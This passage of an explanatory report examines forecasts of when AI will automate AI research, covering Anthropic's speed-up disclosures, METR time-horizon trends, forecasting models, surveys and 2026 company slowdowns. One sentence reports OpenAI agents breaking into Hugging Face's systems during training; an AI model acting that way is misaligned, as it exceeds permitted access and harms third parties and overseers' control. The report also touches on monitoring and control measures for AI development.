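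In May, before the July version took effect, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that its section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR objected to the small sample and wording of a staff survey. It also thought Anthropic had neglected the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

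According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a 1.97-fold speed-up, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

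The two descriptions are equally accurate for 1.97, but they would give readers different ideas of how close the company was to its threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's later statements moved towards that view. In September, according to thezvi, the system card (the document released with a new model that describes its tests) for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. A system card for a Haiku model, from Anthropic's smaller line, gave about 1.7. "At least 1.5" is consistent with 1.97, but anyone who read only the Opus card would not have known that Anthropic had privately considered a figure above two plausible.

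In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors in its share-offering documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A few days later, METR published its estimate of about two, and Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. McCandlish did not say whether it had, but promised that in the coming weeks the company would publish its own analysis of how fast it was progressing, where it stood relative to the threshold, and new safety and security measures.

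Anthropic later stated in a share-offering filing that it had crossed the threshold, based on its current pace and what it expected from its next models. It said it was evaluating the implications but did not say what it would do, according to Rodriguez. Under its plans, Anthropic should by then have taken specific steps to make its models harder to steal and to monitor all AI development inside the company.

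## How the arrival date is forecast and why forecasts differ

Within a week of METR's November report, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved his median forecast of when AI could replace a company's human researchers from about 2030 to 2027. He thinks the event is as likely to come before the median date as after it. That spring, a panel of experts had given a median of 2050 for a more demanding kind of AI.

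Forecasters estimate the arrival date by extending a measured trend, modelling the research process, surveying experts, or pooling many people's forecasts on a platform. Each method can go wrong in its own way, and the forecasts often concern different events.

### Extending a trend

The most widely used trend is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the wait for a longer one is:

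wait = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / present horizon)

Suppose the present horizon is 16 hours. METR's January 2026 data gave a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024, compared with its earlier long-run estimate of roughly 207 days, or about seven months.

| Target horizon | Doublings needed | Wait at 89 days each | Wait at 207 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (one working month) | 3.4 | 300 days | 700 days |
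| 2,000 hours (one working year) | 7.0 | 620 days | 1,440 days |

The choice of period therefore moves the later date by more than two years. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January data, argued that the fast pace was temporary because companies had been putting a rapidly growing share of their compute into reinforcement learning, and that share could not keep growing for long. Its author guessed that progress would slow during 2026 and return to seven-month doublings in 2027.

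Others expect the curve to bend upwards. Benjamin Todd explains in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that many people think an AI that can plan and correct its own errors over several weeks should also manage several months. One reader replied that handling multi-week tasks well does not make a junior developer ready to run a project lasting years. The past data can't settle this, because a straight line and a gentle curve fit them almost equally well.

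The 16-hour starting point is also unreliable. METR reported it as a lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not measure longer horizons well. According to Todd, the longest task in the set took people 30 hours, so the set could do little to distinguish a 16-hour model from a 40-hour one. If the true figure was 32 hours, every date in the table would be one doubling time earlier, which is 89 days in one column and 207 in the other.

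In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a second-hand account, puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a working week and the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would grow from 40 hours to a working month in about 7 months and to a working year in about 20. The slowdown expected for 2026 had not appeared by November 2026.

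### What a long horizon leaves out

An AI with a horizon of a working year might still be unable to build its successor, partly because horizons are usually measured at a 50% success rate. Todd gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14 hours at that rate but only 1 hour at 80%. Reliability matters more in long projects because they have more steps that can fail. If a project has ten steps and one uncorrected failure ruins it, a system that succeeds at each step half the time will finish about one project in a thousand. At 80% per step, it will finish about one in nine.

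Most of the tasks are also ones that a program can check. METR's November tests included some tasks that depend on judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction is more like these tasks than like fixing a bug, and it is harder to train for because the results may take months to come in.

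Work inside AI companies is messier still. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data that Google and OpenAI released about their own research tasks. It finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear instructions and broken tools. Extrapolations from benchmark scores gave task lengths 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of this gap arises because METR measures how long generally skilled programmers take, while a specialist in the particular field might be up to ten times faster.

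Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. OpenAI's own summary of its data gives a quite different impression. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's November update to its September post, reports that agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

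These findings are compatible because an agent can get much better at long tasks and still fail one short task in five, in which case the 80% horizon hardly moves. For autonomous successor-building, the most useful figures may be success rates on particular kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves finished models. The kind of work that improves most slowly could hold up the whole process, even if the average success rate is very high.

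### Modelling the research process

Extending a trend line doesn't account for the possibility that AI speeds up the research behind it. The AI Futures Project tries to include this effect in its model. The forecasters first estimate how much effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency) is needed for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. They then simulate how growing automation speeds up research until AI reaches the level of a "superhuman AI researcher", when the company would do better with AI alone than with a team of the world's best human researchers and no AI.

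The forecast depends heavily on inputs that nobody has measured. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon the coder would need from three years to one. With his four-month doubling time held constant, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

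By August the group had become unhappy with this method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, point out that no one knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they track how fast the excess over 1 doubles. If uplift is 2 today and the excess doubles every six months, uplift will be 3 in six months, 5 in a year and 9 in eighteen months. The new method has a clearer endpoint, but its starting value often comes from staff estimates, which METR's 2025 trial showed can be badly wrong.

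The model also depends on something like the returns parameter, and the historical data are consistent with values above and below 1. The forecasters therefore run it many times with different inputs, which produces very wide ranges. In AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), Lifland's median arrival date for a superhuman coder was 2027 in April 2025 and 2029 after he updated the same kind of model in May. His 80% interval in May ran from 2026 to 2052.

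Two people can also use the same model and disagree. One of Kokotajlo's co-authors at the AI Futures Project said that, apart from the explicit inputs, the biggest difference between the two of them came from a "pure vibes-level difference" about where progress in coding agents was heading. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes intuition as an unavoidable part of forecasting, and values the model mainly for combining many considerations and showing which arguments matter most. That seems a fair description of its use. A date from such a model is a reasoned opinion, and its numerical precision is not a reason to trust it more.

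### Surveys and forecasting platforms

Surveys draw on a much wider group than the few people who build models. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked a panel of experts when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median panellist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming it arrived by then, the experts' median date was 2050. "Superforecasters", people with excellent records on earlier questions, gave 2047.

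AI experts are not necessarily good forecasters, though, and their answers can depend on how a question is worded. The clearest example is a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports that their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

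Some surveys don't include a question about dates. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) mentions one in which 23 of 25 AI experts agreed that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. An expert could agree with that and still not expect an intelligence explosion until 2080.

On forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, people give their own probabilities, can change them at any time, and receive a score when the answer is known. In July 2026, Metaculus's combined forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for a fully general system. Each question has detailed conditions so that people can agree on whether the event has happened, but the conditions can be odd. For example, a fully general system must be able to assemble a complicated model car, though an AI could design and train its successor without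 being able to do that.

Pooling works because individual mistakes partly cancel out, but shared mistakes don't. Suppose each person's date is typically wrong by four years, and half of the variance comes from an error that everyone makes, such as trusting the same misleading benchmark. With 100 forecasters the typical error of the average is:

√(8 + 8/100) ≈ 2.8 years

Adding many more forecasters would hardly change the error they have in common. That shared error is probably large, because people who forecast AI read much the same reports. Forecasters also can't learn much from being scored on questions of this kind, because most of the answers won't be known for years.

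### Company targets

OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is a plan, though people often quote it alongside forecasts. A company can set a target that it has a one-in-three chance of meeting if the target helps it recruit staff or direct spending. The company also decides whether it has met the target, as OpenAI did in September when it announced its automated research intern.

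The target is somewhat informative because OpenAI has seen models that outsiders haven't and is spending a great deal of money on the goal. But it doesn't imply that AI will be building its own successors by then. OpenAI also says in its November update that readers should not take its reporting as an intention to pursue full recursive self-improvement.

Employees' personal predictions, by contrast, come with probabilities. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He has inside knowledge, but also a financial interest in people believing that his company's technology will soon be extremely powerful.

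### The current forecasts

The table includes a September 2026 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers, who described their extrapolation as tentative, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame. The table also includes November forecasts from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

| Who | Event | Condition | Made | Forecast | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
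| Jack Clark | A model fully trains its successor | None stated | May 2026 | Over 60% by end of 2028 | Successor-building |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | November 2026 | Likely in 2027 | Automated AI research |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI can automate all white-collar work | Not restated | November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 | General AI |
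| Hinton, Bengio and others | AI can carry out research projects lasting months | Trends continue | September 2026 | Possible by mid-2028, no probability | Automated research |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI beats strong professionals in all mainly non-physical work | Arrives before 2100 | April–May 2026 | Median 2050 | General AI |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | None stated | July 2026 | August 2028 | General AI |
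| Metaculus | First general AI system | None stated | July 2026 | October 2032 | General AI |
| AI Impacts | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | No major disruption to science | 2023 | 50% by 2047 | General AI |
| OpenAI | AI researcher that advances AI and its safety | Company's plan | Restated 2026 | Target of March 2028, no probability | Automated AI research |

Agents that rewrite their own scaffolds already exist, and none of these forecasts is about them. Only Clark's is directly about AI that builds its successor autonomously. More than half of the rows are about general AI, and a person could accept an early date for automated AI research and a late one for general AI, or the reverse.

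Most of the rows also predate METR's November report. The AI Impacts figure dates from before any model could work on its own for an hour, so it is best read as a record of what researchers thought in 2023.

### Revisions since METR's November report

Before the report, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast at the AI Futures Project, giving a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. His version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026, but Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's estimate implies a speedup of that size in that month. Everyone in the group now expects the superhuman researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

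They reached this in several ways. Extending the recent growth in research taste, meaning the ability to choose good ideas and experiments, gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for how much research AI does gives late 2027, and extending staff reports of uplift gives mid-2028. The group also kept only the simulated histories from its own model that had a 1.7-fold speed-up in November. The median date in those was February 2027, or later when the group also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

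The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because several use METR's estimate or Anthropic's internal data, and a fault in one source would shift many of the dates together. Filtering also can't repair a faulty model. If a model gave less than a 4% chance to what happened, its inputs may have been off, or the model itself may be wrong, in which case keeping its most extreme runs won't fix it. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason for the low probability but could not reach a strong conclusion.

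At the low end of METR's range, AI's own contribution would be a speed-up of only about 1.24 times. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected for the year, according to thezvi, so he would have had little reason to revise his forecast.

Others have changed their forecasts less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under", and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. He complains that forecasters should have made most of these changes months earlier, based on what the companies were already reporting. That is a reasonable criticism of forecasters who ignored those reports, but less so of those who doubted them and wanted an outside check.

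Cotra calculated in November that, by naive extrapolation, extreme superintelligence would arrive within a year. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, sees a reasonable chance of a catastrophe within six months. Mother Jones calls his timing an outlier and reports that most people who worry about such risks expect them in a few years.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Good's prediction that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century was wrong. Vernor Vinge was more careful in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, but the wider range runs until 2030.

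Neither man had much to measure. Later forecasters predicted intermediate steps, which can be scored sooner. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast of the next five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judges most of it right. His misses included the board game Diplomacy, at which AI beat people in 2022, three years earlier than he expected, and a wave of AI-written propaganda that did not appear. The record is impressive, but it is only one forecaster's, and people noticed him partly because he did well.

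His next scenario, *AI 2027*, is harder to score. Many readers took the title as a prediction. Lifland, one of its authors, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the dates matched Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, but that this median had moved later by the time they published. The team still regarded 2027 as one of the most likely single years. The most likely year can come well before the median. For example, if someone gives 2027 a 20% chance and spreads most of the rest thinly over the following decades, the median may be 2031.

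In August 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's speed. Three months later it estimated that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. A forecast can therefore go from looking too fast to looking too slow within months, although these two estimates measure different things and so aren't a direct reversal.

AI progress has surprised Greenblatt in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025), he says he had seen good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, perhaps reaching an 8-hour time horizon by August. Progress was only somewhat faster than before, with the horizon doubling about every 135 days. In 2026, METR reported more acceleration than he had expected.

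The forecast in *METR Time Horizons* may have been further off. *METR Time Horizons* suggested that a horizon of about six months, which it expected in early 2028 if the trend held, would probably be enough to make research inside AI companies twice as fast. METR estimated a doubling of overall progress at Anthropic in October 2026, when the best public models had horizons of about a week. If METR is right, the forecast overestimated how capable a model would have to be before it made a large difference. The Forecasting Research Institute has similarly found that its median expert underestimates progress on benchmarks.

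Recent forecasts of measurable progress have more often been too slow than too fast, with 2025 as a partial exception. This doesn't mean that forecasts of full autonomy are also too late, since Good's forecast was too early and nobody has yet seen full autonomy.

### Different words and different beliefs

Some disagreements would disappear if people specified which event they were forecasting. Clark's forecast and Lifland's sound alike, but Clark's is about AI training a better successor without human help, and Lifland's is about AI surpassing the best human researchers. Either could happen without the other. A system could train a slightly better successor on its own and still do worse than the best researchers, or AI could surpass all the researchers at a company that still required people to approve each training run. The phrase "loss of control" causes more confusion because, as an OpenAI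 employee quoted by thezvi points out, some people use it for human extinction and others for a gradual loss of influence.

Forecasters can disagree even when they use the same definitions. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. According to Epoch, the crucial difference is that Erdil considers benchmark scores weaker evidence of how close such AI is, not that he expects slower progress on benchmarks. The same rise in scores next year could therefore leave both forecasts unchanged.

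The most important factual question is therefore probably whether skill at checkable tasks turns into research judgement, and this can be tested. Erdil's position would become harder to hold if METR's staff began to find AI-designed evaluations useful, or if OpenAI's success rates rose in the areas where they are now lowest. If horizons reached a working month but those results did not improve, Lifland's position would become harder to hold.

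People also disagree about what caused the recent acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Their analysis does not establish how much AI contributed. If spending was the main cause, progress should slow when spending does, but if AI was the main cause, progress may accelerate further, which would make the forecasts for 2027 much more plausible.

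### Deliberate delay

Companies and governments can also move the date on purpose. Lifland and colleagues assume that they won't, which makes their forecast a statement about what is technically possible. To get an actual expectation, one has to add the chance of a slowdown. With made-up numbers, suppose a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 has a 60% chance without a slowdown and 20% with one, and a slowdown has a 40% chance of happening:

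0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.44

Someone who quotes the 60% and someone who quotes the 44% may agree about everything.

Slowdowns were hypothetical until 2026. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. According to the Associated Press, the company paused training of its latest models in September until it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported soon afterwards that OpenAI had shelved a release planned for October.

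Anthropic followed on 30 November, when Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay. The company used the time to strengthen security and monitoring, and found and fixed over 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

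Amodei also introduced a 14-day waiting period after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, Anthropic may use the model for safety work but not to make future models more capable. He wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. He rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

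A waiting period would only slightly delay the first model that can build its successor, since people and older models can continue the research during the wait. It would matter much more afterwards. If each generation takes 180 days, a 14-day wait adds at most 8% and a 90-day wait at most 50%. Once AI has cut the work to 30 days, the same 90-day wait could make each generation take four times as long. New models could then be put to use in research at most about four times a year, however capable they became.

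A delay at one company has less effect on the arrival date because, by Amodei's estimate, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is two weeks ahead and waits six weeks, a rival gets there first and the date moves by only two weeks. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had made much the same point earlier in the year, saying it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training on its own while competitors carried on (Fortune, 2026). The November delay departs slightly from that view.

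Opponents object to legal limits for different reasons. Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed with Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, according to The Indian Express. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay, the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam argues that the regulator would become a single point of failure and that the rules would favour companies that can afford many lawyers. Speaking to Scientific American about an earlier Anthropic proposal, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said there was "zero chance" of a slowdown because some competitors would never agree to it.

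Others think the limits are too weak. Common Dreams reports in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. thezvi supports much of Amodei's plan but doubts that its audits and risk reports would have any force.

A more practical difficulty is that forecasters have only Anthropic's word for how long the delays are. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training begin. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. The schedule probably did move, because Anthropic's share-offering documents had mentioned a delay of more than a month in October, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.
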